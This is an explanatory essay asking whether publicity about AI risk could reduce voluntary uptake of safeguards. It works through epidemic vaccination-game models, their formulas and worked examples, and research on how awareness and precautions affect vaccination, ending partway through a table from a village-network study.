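# Does publicised AI risk reduce voluntary uptake of safeguards, as awareness can reduce vaccination in epidemic games?

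## What is a vaccination game, and why does voluntary uptake fall short?

An AI safeguard here means any measure, taken by anyone, that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Many safeguards are optional. Users choose whether to check a chatbot's answers, and companies that deploy or develop AI systems choose how much monitoring and testing to do beyond what the law requires. In some mathematical models of epidemics, spreading awareness of a disease lowers voluntary vaccination, because alarmed people take easier precautions such as masks, which makes infection less likely and vaccination less worthwhile. Could warnings and incident reports (public accounts of harm, or of a near miss, involving an AI system) similarly reduce the use of voluntary AI safeguards, rather than encourage it as one might expect?

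The epidemic result builds on the vaccination game, a simpler model without publicity. In this game, people decide whether to vaccinate by weighing the drawbacks of the vaccine against their risk of infection, which depends on how many others vaccinate.

### R0 and the herd immunity threshold

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, gives the 1918 influenza as an example with an R0 close to 2. At that rate, one case leads to two, those two lead to four, and so on while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

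Immunity slows the growth. If a share p of the population is immune, the same share of the contacts that would have passed on the disease no longer do, and each case infects only R0(1 − p) others. Once that number drops below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. This happens when p exceeds the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. The threshold is 50% for an R0 of 2, 80% for 5, and about 93% for 15, which is roughly the R0 of measles.

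A disease can disappear while a fair number of people remain unvaccinated, because each vaccination protects the person who has it and also closes one route by which the disease could have reached somebody else. That second benefit goes to people who did nothing to get it.

### The game of Bauch and Earn

Most later work builds on the version of the game in *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004). Parents decide whether to vaccinate a newborn against a disease that is always in circulation. The vaccine works perfectly and for life, people mix at random, and everyone knows enough about the disease to work out the lifetime risk of going unvaccinated. Everyone also perceives the same costs, which affect the decision only through their ratio. This ratio, the relative vaccination cost r, is the perceived cost of vaccinating divided by the perceived cost of being infected.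 An r of 0.25 means that a parent regards the vaccine, with its side effects and inconvenience, as a quarter as bad as the disease.

The infection risk takes a little more work. When a disease has settled to a steady level, each case must infect exactly one other person, which can only be true if the susceptible share of the population is 1/R0. If more people vaccinate, infections fall until this holds again. New susceptible people arrive by birth in proportion to 1 − p, the share of newborns who go unvaccinated, and they leave the susceptible group without ever catching the disease (by dying of something else) in proportion to 1/R0. The ratio of the two, 1/(R0(1 − p)), is therefore the chance that an unvaccinated person gets through life uninfected. The infection risk is the remainder:

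infection risk = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

Above the herd immunity threshold the risk is simply zero.

Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate the choice compactly. If the cost of infection counts as 1, a vaccinated person pays r for certain and an unvaccinated person pays, on average, the infection risk. The incentive to vaccinate is the infection risk minus r. When it is positive more people vaccinate, which lowers the risk; when it is negative fewer do, which raises it. Coverage comes to rest where the infection risk equals r and people are indifferent. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the equilibrium uptake, the share vaccinated at which nobody gains by switching:

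equilibrium uptake = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

For a disease with an R0 of 5 and a vaccine with an r of 0.25, equilibrium uptake is 1 − 1/3.75, or 73.3%, which is below the herd immunity threshold of 80%. The remaining 26.7% each have a 25% chance of catching the disease during their lives, so 6.7% of the whole population catch it. The table shows the same disease at other levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Share of whole population infected | Cheaper choice when r = 0.25 |
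|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | Vaccinate |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | Vaccinate |
| 70% | 33.3% | 10% | Vaccinate |
| 73.3% | 25% | 6.7% | Neither |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | Do not vaccinate |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | Do not vaccinate |

Coverage and the infected share add up to 80% in every row, so each additional vaccination up to the threshold prevents one infection. A person who vaccinates at the equilibrium removes their own 25% risk of infection, which is only a quarter of that benefit. The other three quarters go to other people, and nobody in the model takes that part into account. This is free-riding, which means declining a protection that has drawbacks because other people's protection already lowers one's own risk. A parent can free-ride without being cynical, by comparing the two risks to their own child correctly and ignoring the effect on other children.

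At 73.3% coverage, the average person bears harm equal to a quarter of an infection, from either the vaccine or the disease. At 80% coverage, nobody would fall ill and the average harm would drop to a fifth of an infection (0.8 × 0.25), but no individual has a reason to change their decision. *Open-Minded Imitation Can Achieve Near-Optimal Vaccination Coverage* (Xin, Gerberry and Just, 2018) proves for a related game, played before a single outbreak, that total harm is lowest exactly at the herd immunity threshold whenever vaccination is no more harmful than infection. Wang and colleagues describe a more general game in which people value the vaccine differently, and self-interested uptake still falls below the best level for the community unless self-interest already leads everyone to vaccinate.

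Wang and colleagues point out that the vaccination game resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, to which it is often compared, only when coverage is high. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When vaccination coverage is low, a self-interested person wants the vaccine, which is why the game usually ends with most people vaccinated.

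The shortfall shrinks as r falls. If r is 0.01 instead of 0.25, equilibrium uptake is 79.8% and only 0.2% of people ever catch the disease. Self-interest still cannot eliminate the disease in the model, because uptake reaches the threshold only when r is zero, but the gap is slight when people see almost no downside to the vaccine.

### When nobody vaccinates

As r rises, uptake falls slowly and then fast. With an R0 of 5, uptake is 60% when r is 0.5, 33% when r is 0.7, and zero when r is 0.8. As the first row of the table shows, an unvaccinated person's risk is highest when nobody else has vaccinated. That maximum is 1 − 1/R0, here 80%, which is also the herd immunity threshold. If r is above it, the vaccine is not worth having even for someone who would be the only person vaccinated, and the disease circulates as though no vaccine existed.

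Bauch and Earn applied this part of the model to vaccine scares, in which r jumps because people come to fear the vaccine. They found that a scare tends to reduce uptake more for a more contagious disease. At an r of 0.25, equilibrium uptake is 91% for a disease with an R0 of 15 and 73% for one with an R0 of 5, and a scare that pushes r to 0.95 takes both to zero. They also concluded that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even when the perceived risk of the vaccine has fallen a long way. Part of the difficulty is that the incentive to vaccinate shrinks as coverage recovers. Suppose r returns to 0.25 when nobody is vaccinated. For the disease with an R0 of 5, the incentive is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 at first, but by the time coverage is back at 70% it has shrunk to 0.08, so people have little incentive to vaccinate over the last few points of recovery.

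People do not mix at random, and the pattern of their contacts affects uptake. Tjikundi and Broom calculated the equilibrium on recorded networks of real contacts, including one of 86 people in a Malawian village. When the vaccine's relative cost, r, was at most about 0.39, uptake in the village was higher than in a randomly mixing population with about the same number of contacts per person. Above that, it was lower. In networks where a few people have very many contacts, uptake starts higher and falls faster as r grows. Contact structure therefore changes how strongly r affects uptake, but in every network they tried, a higher r meant less vaccination.

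### Copying instead of calculating

A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone calculates a lifetime infection risk. Evolutionary games drop that assumption. In an evolutionary game, strategies spread because people copy those who did better, and nobody needs to know the best choice. Chris Bauch, the first author of the 2004 paper, introduced this approach to vaccination in 2005. Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model*, write his central equation as

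rate of change of x = κx(1 − x)(ωI − 1)

Here x is the share of parents who favour vaccinating and I is the share of the population currently infected. The term x(1 − x) measures how often parents who favour vaccinating meet parents who don't, and κ measures how quickly they copy each other when they meet. The last bracket compares the two strategies. Parents use the current level of infection as a rule of thumb for the danger, and ω measures how strongly they react to it relative to their fear of the vaccine. Vaccinating looks like the better choice and spreads when ωI is above 1, while refusal spreads when it is below 1.

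Some of the earlier results still hold. A fully vaccinated population is unstable, because when there are no infections people see only the vaccine's drawbacks. If people are not very worried about the disease, the vaccine never catches on. Otherwise there is a mixed state with some vaccination and some infection, but the population may now never settle there. High uptake drives infections down, parents see little disease and more of them refuse the vaccine, unvaccinated children accumulate until there is an outbreak, and the outbreak makes vaccination attractive again. Whether these swings fade or continue forever depends on κ and ω. Chang and colleagues explain that uptake settles when people copy slowly or react weakly to the level of infection, and cycles when they copy fast or react strongly. The swings are wider the higher either number is.

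Uptake can swing widely over these cycles. Wang and colleagues report a simulation of a measles-like disease in which parents respond to remembered levels of infection, with a memory of about four months. The mechanism is different but the feedback is similar. Uptake climbs as high as 96%, above the 93% threshold, but averages less than 80%, with epidemics about twelve years apart. A survey taken in a year of high uptake would greatly overstate how well voluntary vaccination was working.

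Some evidence suggests that real uptake has moved this way. In England and Wales, whooping cough vaccination fell abruptly during a scare in the mid-1970s, large epidemics followed, and coverage recovered. In *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (2012), Bauch and Samit Bhattacharyya compared several models with data from that scare and the later one over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The best-fitting model combined copying with a response to the level of disease, and models that lacked either did worse. For whooping cough, it also gave good predictions up to ten years ahead. This evidence is limited because it covers only two scares and the modellers had to specify the rise and fall of fear themselves.

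Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*, modelled copying differently. Their game suits influenza, for which people choose each year whether to vaccinate. After they choose, an outbreak follows, and each person then compares their loss with one other person's and may copy that person's choice for the next season. The more their own loss exceeds the other person's, the more likely they are to copy. The loss is r for the vaccinated, 1 for the infected, and 0 for the unvaccinated who stayed well.

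One might expect such people to find their way to the rational equilibrium by trial and error. In a randomly mixing population with a cheap vaccine they end up below it, Xin and colleagues report. The cause is that people compare single outcomes and not averages. Suppose that everyone always copies the more fortunate of the two. A vaccinated person then gives up the vaccine after meeting any unvaccinated person who stayed healthy, while an unvaccinated person takes it up only after being infected and meeting somebody vaccinated. The flows balance when half of the unvaccinated fall ill, however cheap the vaccine is. For a single outbreak with an R0 of 5 and an r of 0.25, the standard equations put rational uptake at about 77% and uptake under strict copying at about 72%. (The 77% is higher than the 73.3% of the earlier example because the risk is that of one outbreak and not of a lifetime.)

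This result depends on the exact rule for copying, so it is uncertain how far it can be relied on. Xin and colleagues changed the rule so that people seldom compare themselves with others but are very ready to switch when they do, even to a choice that did slightly worse. Under this rule, which they call open-minded, uptake can get arbitrarily close to the herd immunity threshold.

The outcome changes again when players are on a network, where each copies only neighbours and catches the disease only from them. Wang and colleagues call this a double-edged sword because, compared with random mixing, a network raises vaccination when the vaccine's cost is low but strongly suppresses it once the cost passes a certain point. On a simple grid, a low enough cost even eliminates the disease, which cannot happen in the 2004 game. Daniel Rosenbloom, one of the paper's authors, rejected the view that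 free-riding makes voluntary vaccination fail, and told R&D World that "a population of self-interested people can defeat an epidemic". However, this success is fragile because it depends on how costly people believe the vaccine to be.

### Strategic substitutes and complements

Economists call protections strategic substitutes if other people's adoption weakens my reason to adopt, and strategic complements if it strengthens that reason. Vaccination in Bauch and Earn's game is a clear case of substitutes: with each row down the table, the infection risk falls and so does the incentive to vaccinate. Free-riding requires substitutes, because when protections are complements, other people's adoption gives nobody a reason to go without.

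Actions are complements when the payoff from taking them rises with the number of others who do the same. Copying alone does not turn substitutes into complements. In Bauch's 2005 model, a larger number of vaccinators means more people to copy, so behaviour changes faster, but it does not make vaccinating more worthwhile.

Social approval can keep vaccination coverage high. Wang and colleagues point out that several Western countries have kept coverage against polio and diphtheria above the threshold for decades, some without compulsion. The basic game cannot explain this for any vaccine that has drawbacks. A model by Tamer Oraby and colleagues explains it by adding a social reward to the 2005 model. The reward for vaccinating or refusing grows with the number of people who make the same choice. If this pressure is strong enough relative to the vaccine's drawbacks, universal vaccination becomes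 stable even when the disease is gone. The model also closely fits British whooping cough vaccine coverage from 1967 to 2010. But because the reward can also reinforce refusal, the model has two stable outcomes over a wide range of conditions, in which either everybody vaccinates or nobody does. Which one the population reaches depends on where it starts.

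## How can spreading awareness of a disease lower vaccination?

Awareness is knowledge of a current risk that people get from media, officials or acquaintances and that may change their behaviour. It has no role in the basic vaccination game, where everyone already knows the risk and the vaccine is the only protection. It does have a role once people can also take precautions, such as wearing masks, washing their hands or avoiding crowds, which give partial protection for little money or effort.

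People who hear that a disease is spreading take precautions, such as wearing masks, that make them less likely to catch it and pass it on. The vaccine then prevents less harm, while its drawbacks stay the same. Some people who would have vaccinated decide against it, and uptake falls until the risk of going unvaccinated again matches the drawbacks of the vaccine. This can happen even when people are careful and well informed, since someone who wears a mask and skips the vaccine may have judged the remaining risk correctly.

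Replacing a vaccine with a mask differs from free-riding, which depends on what other people do. A person could make that replacement even if their neighbours took no protection at all. In an epidemic the two occur together, because a mask also protects the wearer's neighbours, who then have less reason to vaccinate even if they wear no mask themselves.

### The earlier example with precautions added

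Bauch and Earn did not include precautions in their game, but their formula extends to them easily. The figures below are an illustration of that extension and not published results. Take the same disease, with an R0 of 5, and the same vaccine, with a relative cost r of 0.25. Suppose that awareness leads everybody to take lasting precautions that cost nothing and cut transmission by a share k. One case in an unvaccinated population then infects R0(1 − k) others instead of R0, and the equilibrium uptake becomes

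equilibrium uptake = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − k)(1 − r))

With k at 30%, the disease spreads like one with an R0 of 3.5, and the herd immunity threshold drops from 80% to 71.4%. If coverage stayed at 73.3%, the disease would die out. But the vaccine would then not be worth getting, so uptake falls to 61.9%, where an unvaccinated person's risk is back at 25%. Because the unvaccinated share of the population rises from 26.7% to 38.1%, the share that ever catches the disease rises from 6.7% to 9.5%.

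| Cut in transmission from precautions | Equilibrium uptake | Infection risk if unvaccinated | Share of whole population infected | Average harm (infection = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 25% | 6.7% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 61.9% | 25% | 9.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 46.7% | 25% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 11.1% | 25% | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| 73.3% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 76% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.17 |
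| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

As long as anybody vaccinates, precautions leave everyone's expected harm at r. Fewer people vaccinate and more get infected, but the total harm is unchanged, so the free protection makes nobody better off.

Only part of the 11.4-point fall in uptake is a loss to the community. The threshold itself dropped by 8.6 points because precautions now prevent some of the spread, so those vaccinations are no longer needed to stop the disease. The other 2.9 points widen the shortfall that free-riding causes, from 6.7 points below the threshold to 9.5 (figures are rounded).

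A person's own precautions can give them reason to drop the vaccine, even if nobody else is cautious. If one person took precautions while everybody else carried on as before, that person's lifetime risk would fall from 25% to about 19%, which is already too low for the vaccine to be worth taking. If everybody took precautions and coverage had not yet changed, the risk would fall to zero, giving each person more reason to drop the vaccine.

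Once precautions cut transmission by about 73%, nobody vaccinates. This matches the original uptake because, in this model, blocking a given share of transmission has the same effect as vaccinating that share of people. Further precautions then reduce infections, since vaccination can't fall any further, but infections stay above their original 6.7% until the cut exceeds about 79%. Moderate precautions can therefore leave more people infected than either no precautions or very strong ones.

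Awareness raises infections most when r, the vaccine's relative cost, is high but some people still find the vaccine worth having. When r is 0.01, precautions that cut transmission by 30% lower uptake from 79.8% to 71.1%, but infections rise only from 0.2% to 0.3% of the population. When r is 0.7, the same precautions lower uptake from 33.3% to 4.8% and raise infections from 46.7% to 66.7%. When r is 0.8 or more, nobody gets vaccinated even without the precautions, so the precautions lower infections from 80% to 71.4%.

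These comparisons are between settled states. In the short run, precautions reduce infections, but infections rise later as more newborns go unvaccinated. The calculation also assumes that people keep up their precautions when the disease is rare, and that awareness doesn't change r. News that makes the disease seem worse would lower r and raise uptake.

The effect is weaker when precautions are themselves a burden. If their burden on the unvaccinated is a twentieth of that of an infection, uptake falls only to 64.3% and infections rise only to 7.1%, because going without the vaccine is less attractive. The average burden is still 0.25.

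### More information, less vaccination

Li, Li and Li (2018) gave the most precisely defined version of the claim that information suppresses vaccination, in *The Impact of Information Dissemination on Vaccination in Multiplex Networks*. A multiplex network connects the same people through more than one layer. Theirs has a contact layer, through which the disease spreads, and an information layer, through which people learn about it. The two layers can differ, since people hear news from acquaintances they never meet in person.

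An unvaccinated person in the model is susceptible, alert or infected. Susceptible people can become alert when they hear of infection from neighbours in the information layer. The chance of this rises with the share of those neighbours who are infected and with a sensitivity that is the same for everyone. Alert people take precautions such as wearing masks and washing their hands, so in the simulations each infected contact is half as likely to infect them. People can stop being alert, and those who recover from the disease become susceptible again.

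Vaccination happens before each epidemic season. The vaccine works perfectly, so vaccinated people take no further part in that season. Disease and information then spread among the rest until the level of infection settles. Between seasons, each person chooses a neighbour in the information layer to copy, much as in the influenza game of Fu and colleagues.

The vaccine costs r and an infection costs 1. Everyone unvaccinated also pays a small communication cost, which grows with the amount of information and which Li and colleagues included to encourage vaccination. In a population where everyone has a similar number of contacts, uptake comes to rest where

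infection risk + communication cost = r

This is the condition from Bauch and Earn's game with one extra term. More information raises the communication cost, which encourages vaccination, but it also lowers the infection risk at any given level of vaccine coverage, which discourages it.

Li and colleagues ran the model on random networks, where most people have a similar number of contacts, and on scale-free networks, where a few people have very many. More information lowered uptake when r was between 0.5 and 0.7 on the random networks and between 0.2 and 0.7 on the scale-free networks. Within a range of vaccine costs, it also raised long-run infection levels. Their explanation is that information protects people during one season, and the smaller epidemic leads fewer of them to vaccinate before the next.

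When r was lower than this, information changed neither uptake nor infections, although the formula in the worked example would predict a modest fall in uptake there too. The simulations probably differ from the formula because uptake at low r is close to the herd immunity threshold, which information did not visibly change in these simulations. When r was above 0.7, nobody vaccinated and more information led to fewer infections, as in the bottom rows of the table.

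Information reduced the social cost, the population's total cost of vaccines, infections and communication, only when r was above 0.7. Below that it made no difference. This fits the worked example, in which the average cost stays at r while some people vaccinate and others do not. Li and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide authorities in regulating information during an epidemic. But more information never raised the social cost, so by this measure the case for withholding it is weak. Anyone arguing for withholding it would have to claim that an infection does more harm than people consider when deciding whether to vaccinate.

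Li and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because of how they model information. They set the amount of information with a strength coefficient, α. When α is 1, only the disease spreads, and lower values mean more information. Their equations also multiply every unvaccinated person's chance of infection by α, whether or not that person is alert. Lowering α from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore cuts infectious contact by a quarter even if nobody takes precautions. The paper describes α only as the tendency and intensity of information dissemination, though the cut could perhaps represent time that people spend exchanging news instead of meeting.

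The same choice explains their finding that information raises the epidemic threshold, the transmission rate above which the disease can spread. The threshold is μ/(αΛ), where μ is the recovery rate and Λ is a number that summarises the structure of the contact layer. This formula includes neither people's sensitivity to information nor the protection that alertness gives them. The threshold rises because α scales down infection, so it would rise even if alert people took no precautions.

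Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied only people's sensitivity to information, which leaves the direct effect of α unchanged. On scale-free networks, greater sensitivity lowered uptake when r was between 0.2 and 0.65, so part of the fall there is behavioural, through the alert state. On random networks, sensitivity affected neither uptake nor social cost, which suggests that the fall for r between 0.5 and 0.7 comes mostly from the direct effect of α. The model is good evidence that less transmission means less voluntary vaccination, but weaker evidence that awareness is what lowers the transmission.

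### Why the epidemic can shrink when vaccination collapses

Kabir, Kuga and Tanimoto (2019), in *Effect of information spreading to suppress the disease contagion*, came to the more favourable conclusion that spreading information can subdue an epidemic. They divided susceptible, infected and vaccinated people into aware and unaware groups, let information spread through a randomly mixing population during each season, and tried three rules by which people might revise their decision to vaccinate.

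Jun Tanimoto, one of the three, later studied a similar model on networks in *Media Information Effect Hampering the Spread of Disease* (Tanimoto, 2021). The disease has an R0 of 2.5, and awareness passes from person to person. Aware people are less likely to catch the disease, by 30% in the parameters he lists, and their precautions carry no cost in the model. The vaccine protects a person either fully or not at all, and he ran the model for every combination of the probability that it works and its relative cost.

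Uptake collapsed in these simulations as well. On a scale-free network with awareness, hardly anyone vaccinated unless the vaccine was very cheap and reasonably effective. Yet the epidemic became much smaller and the average payoff rose. Tanimoto attributes the improvement to the precautions and not to vaccination. (The chapter's abstract states that awareness improves vaccination coverage, but the results that he describes show the opposite.)

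Both groups of modellers found that information can reduce vaccination, but they disagree over whether infections then rise or fall. Most of the disagreement probably comes from whether their populations have passed the point at which vaccination stops. In the worked example, infections rise as people take more precautions until that point, then fall as precautions increase further. Li and colleagues also found fewer infections once r was too high for anybody to vaccinate. If a disease is less contagious, a smaller cut in transmission is enough to stop vaccination. By the formula above, with r at 0.5, the cut needed is 60% for a disease with an R0 of 5 but only 20% for one with an R0 of 2.5. These figures do not carry over exactly to Tanimoto's model, which has separate seasons and people who copy one another, but the direction should be the same.

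How well the vaccine works matters too. A population that abandons a perfect vaccine loses a lot of protection, but if the vaccine often fails, it may lose less than it gains from masks. Many of the combinations Tanimoto tried involve a vaccine that is expensive, unreliable or both, while Li and colleagues assumed a perfect one throughout.

Awareness can also increase vaccination in models of this kind. In *Investigating the Interpersonal Awareness Impact the Spread of Diseases*, Chakraborty and Kabir (2025) modelled a single season in which people learn of the disease from encounters and from the media. Effective awareness reduced infections and increased vaccination coverage. But they also describe conditions in which people rely on awareness instead of getting vaccinated, and in which infections fall even though the vaccine has become more expensive.

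### When people choose their precautions

In the models so far, aware people take precautions automatically and decide only whether to vaccinate. *Braess's Paradox in Epidemic Game* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) makes precautions a choice too. Before each season of a flu-like disease, each person chooses to vaccinate, take precautions (which the paper calls self-protection) or do nothing. An infection costs 1. In the main simulations, the vaccine costs 0.4 and always works, while precautions cost 0.1 and give full protection with probability δ and none otherwise. Between seasons, people again copy their neighbours.

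Zhang and colleagues then made precautions better by raising δ step by step, on a grid of 2,500 people. Below a δ of about 0.3, this had no effect because nobody used precautions. Between about 0.3 and 0.4, people gradually switched to precautions from both vaccination and doing nothing, and the epidemic grew. Above that range, nobody vaccinated, and raising δ further made the epidemic smaller.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern, although people in the model copy others instead of calculating. Precautions give more protection for their cost than the vaccine once their effectiveness, δ, exceeds 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which is close to where people began to use them. Someone who takes precautions gains from switching to the vaccine only if their remaining risk of infection is greater than the extra cost of 0.3. For that to happen, an unprotected person's risk must exceed about 43%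 when δ is 0.3, and 50% when δ is 0.4. The better the precautions are, the more widespread the disease has to be before the vaccine is worth having. Each person who switches from a perfect vaccine to precautions that fail more often than they work also adds to the number who can catch and spread the disease.

In the middle range, the population's combined payoff also fell as the epidemic grew, even though precautions cost less than the vaccine. The average cost did not change in the worked example because people who calculate correctly keep it equal to the vaccine's cost. Nothing keeps the two equal when people copy their neighbours instead.

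Zhang and colleagues named the result after Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can lengthen everybody's journey when each driver picks the route that is quickest for them. Improving one of the options has a similar effect here. They found the paradox on random, scale-free and randomly mixing networks as well as on the grid, provided that precautions cost less than the vaccine and the vaccine less than an infection. The epidemics were larger on the grid, where people who did nothing could form clusters surrounded by protected neighbours.

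Free-riding returns when precautions work very well (high δ). Enough people are then protected that the risk to everyone else falls, and a growing number take no protection at all. They are free-riding on other people's precautions, because nobody is vaccinating at this point. The epidemic still shrinks as δ rises, so the free-riding does not cancel the benefit of more effective precautions.

This model varies how well precautions work, not how many people know about the disease. The two are related because public information often consists of advice on how to protect oneself, and Zhang and colleagues make this connection when they warn that better knowledge and protective skills could enlarge an epidemic. Their warning applies only to moderately effective precautions. In their model, a campaign that taught precautions good enough to replace the vaccine would reduce infections, and one that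 taught useless precautions would change nothing because people would not keep them up.

Iwamura, Tanimoto and Fukuda's *Effect of intermediate defense measures in voluntary vaccination games* (2016) is less favourable to precautions than Tanimoto's later work. It adds masks, gargling and hand-washing as a middle option between vaccinating and not vaccinating, and also tests a continuous range of options between the two. Neither addition helped to control the disease, and in some cases it made matters worse.

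*Disease Interventions Can Interfere with One Another through Disease-Behaviour Interactions* (Andrews and Bauch, 2015) estimates how large the substitution might be for a real disease, seasonal influenza. Andrews and Bauch simulated 10,000 people on a contact network derived from census data for Portland, Oregon. Over the autumn and winter, people decide whether to get vaccinated based on their memory of past seasons and the infections they see among their contacts. They decide separately whether to take precautions when they or their contacts are ill. They also care to some extent about infecting others. The vaccine works 70% of the time and precautions work 40% of the time. Andrews and Bauch kept 100 sets of parameters that gave realistic behaviour, with 30 to 40% of people vaccinated each season.

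They then compared vaccine uptake with and without the option of taking precautions, and found that the option usually lowered uptake by 5 to 15 percentage points. The drop was largest at intermediate vaccine costs, because people accept a low-cost vaccine and refuse a high-cost one whether or not they can take precautions. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much simpler model. Having a vaccine available also made healthy people less likely to take precautions, by a similar amount.

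Precautions still reduced infections slightly, however. Removing them from the simulation increased the share of people infected each season by about 1 to 2 percentage points, while removing the vaccine increased it by about 5 to 10. Andrews and Bauch attribute the difference to the vaccine being more effective. Infections fall when people give up precautions for the vaccine, but when they give up the vaccine for precautions, most of the benefit is lost. Making precautions easier therefore reduced influenza only a little in their model, while making the vaccine cheaper reduced it a lot. This difference could change if precautions became more effective, rather than just more common.

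This model is more realistic than the others, but it does not measure how people substitute one protection for another. The researchers matched it to typical levels of vaccination, precaution and infection, and the substitution follows from the decision rule they assumed. The 5 to 15 point figure is best read as the size of effect compatible with ordinary influenza seasons if people weigh their protections in roughly this way.

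This process also assumes that awareness first increases precautions, which may not happen. In the model in Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, people choose how much to socialise and how long to keep seeking vaccination during an outbreak. The trade-off between protections appears here too, since people faced a higher risk and kept seeking vaccination for longer when official guidelines allowed more socialising.

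But in their model, awareness is a worry that grows with the number of people infected and ends only when a person becomes immune. Vaccination ends the worry, so awareness made people vaccinate for longer. It also made them socialise more, and infections rose slightly. They probably socialised more because recovering from the disease also ends the worry, which makes infection less bad compared with staying susceptible and anxious. Both effects are the reverse of what Li and colleagues assumed.

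## When does risk information raise vaccination in the models?

A warning can make an infection seem worse, as well as easier to avoid. Someone who reads that a disease often leaves lasting damage has a stronger reason to vaccinate, even if their chance of catching it hasn't changed. In the vaccination game, the warning raises the perceived cost of infection, so r, the vaccine's relative cost, falls and uptake rises. Li and colleagues could not have found this effect, because they fixed the costs of vaccination and infection.

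In models where people decide only about the vaccine, they can respond to fear of infection only by vaccinating. In the simulations in *Modeling Epidemic Dynamics of Mutant Strains with Evolutionary Game-based Vaccination Behavior* (2026), people weighed the vaccine against the threat from an original strain and a mutant one, and greater perceived risk made them considerably more willing to vaccinate. Kumar, Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Estimating the epidemic threshold under individual vaccination behaviour and adaptive social connections*, also found that uptake grew with the number of people who thought infection risky. The effect on uptake is harder to predict when a warning also prompts other precautions.

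### How much worse infection must seem

The worked example can include both effects. As before, precautions cut transmission by a share k and cost nothing. The warning now also lowers the vaccine's relative cost from r to r′. Equilibrium uptake goes from 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)) to 1 − 1/(R0(1 − k)(1 − r′)), so it rises only if

(1 − k)(1 − r′) > 1 − r

R0 cancels out, so the condition is the same for measles as for influenza, provided that some people vaccinate to begin with.

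With an R0 of 5 and an r of 0.25, uptake starts at 73.3%. Suppose a warning leads to precautions that cut transmission by 10%, and r falls to 0.15. The left side is then 0.765 and the right side 0.75, so uptake rises, but only to 73.9%. The precautions alone would have lowered uptake to 70.4%, and the fall in r alone would have raised it to 76.5%.

If k is at least as large as r, no warning can raise uptake, however frightening. Before the warning, unvaccinated people accept an infection risk equal to r. At most, a warning could make them unwilling to accept any risk, which would raise uptake to the herd immunity threshold. But precautions lower that threshold, and when k equals r they lower it exactly to the old level of uptake. In the example, this happens when precautions cut transmission by 25%.

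When the vaccine's drawbacks are small, a warning can therefore do little to raise vaccination. If r is 0.05, precautions that cut transmission by just 5% rule out any rise in vaccination. If r is 0.5, a warning can outweigh a 10% cut in transmission by making infection seem 12.5% worse.

Infections can fall even when uptake does not rise, because people who fear the disease more settle at a lower level of risk. In the example, uptake rises by barely half a percentage point, but the share of the population that ever catches the disease drops from 6.7% to 3.9%. The next table shows how much worse infection must seem for each improvement, if r starts at 0.25 and people's view of the vaccine doesn't change.

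| Cut in transmission from precautions | For uptake to rise | For infections to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% worse | 4% worse |
| 10% | 50% worse | 8% worse |
| 20% | Four times as bad | 19% worse |
| 30% | Impossible | 32% worse |

A warning that makes infection seem 20% worse and cuts transmission by 10% would lower vaccination but still reduce disease, so uptake alone is a poor measure of whether the warning worked.

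The calculation treats k and r′ as independent, which they probably are not, since the fear that lowers r also encourages precautions. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic*, modelled this side of the problem without a vaccine. People in their model start taking precautions when

effectiveness × transmission rate × perceived risk × share infected > cost of precautions

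where the share infected counts only people who take no precautions. A higher perceived risk makes this easier to satisfy, so a more alarming warning would tend to raise k as well as lower r. There is a limit to this, however. Precautions were most common when they were moderately effective, because very effective ones left so few infections that people had less reason to keep them up.

People who took precautions also caught the disease less often than those who didn't. If a vaccine were available, the people who ignored the advice on precautions would therefore gain the most from it. A warning might then lower uptake among the cautious and raise it among everyone else, a difference that average uptake would hide.

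For the same reason, an awareness campaign's effect on vaccination depends on its message. In the influenza simulation by Andrews and Bauch, emphasising the harm of infection supported both vaccination and precautions and significantly reduced infections, but making precautions easier, for example by telling people how to avoid flu, led them to vaccinate less.

### News from neighbours and news from the whole population

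Timing also matters. In several of the models in which awareness lowers uptake, people must decide before the season starts whether to vaccinate, so news of an outbreak can prompt only other precautions until the next season. *Epidemic prevalence information on social networks mediates emergent collective outcomes* (Sharma, Menon and colleagues, 2017) instead lets people vaccinate while the disease is spreading.

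Sharma and colleagues modelled people who calculate whether it is best to take a vaccine that works immediately. More infection makes the vaccine more attractive, and more immunity among a person's contacts makes it less attractive. The researchers compared people who judge the level of infection by their own contacts with people who judge it by the whole population.

One of their simulations used the recorded social network of 1,180 people in a village in southern India, who had about ten contacts each. At the start, 0.5% of the villagers were infected and nobody had been vaccinated.

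| Information people used | Vaccinated | Infected | When vaccination began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections among their own contacts | 22% | 17% | Almost at once |
| Infections in the whole population | 19% | 42% | After about two infectious periods |

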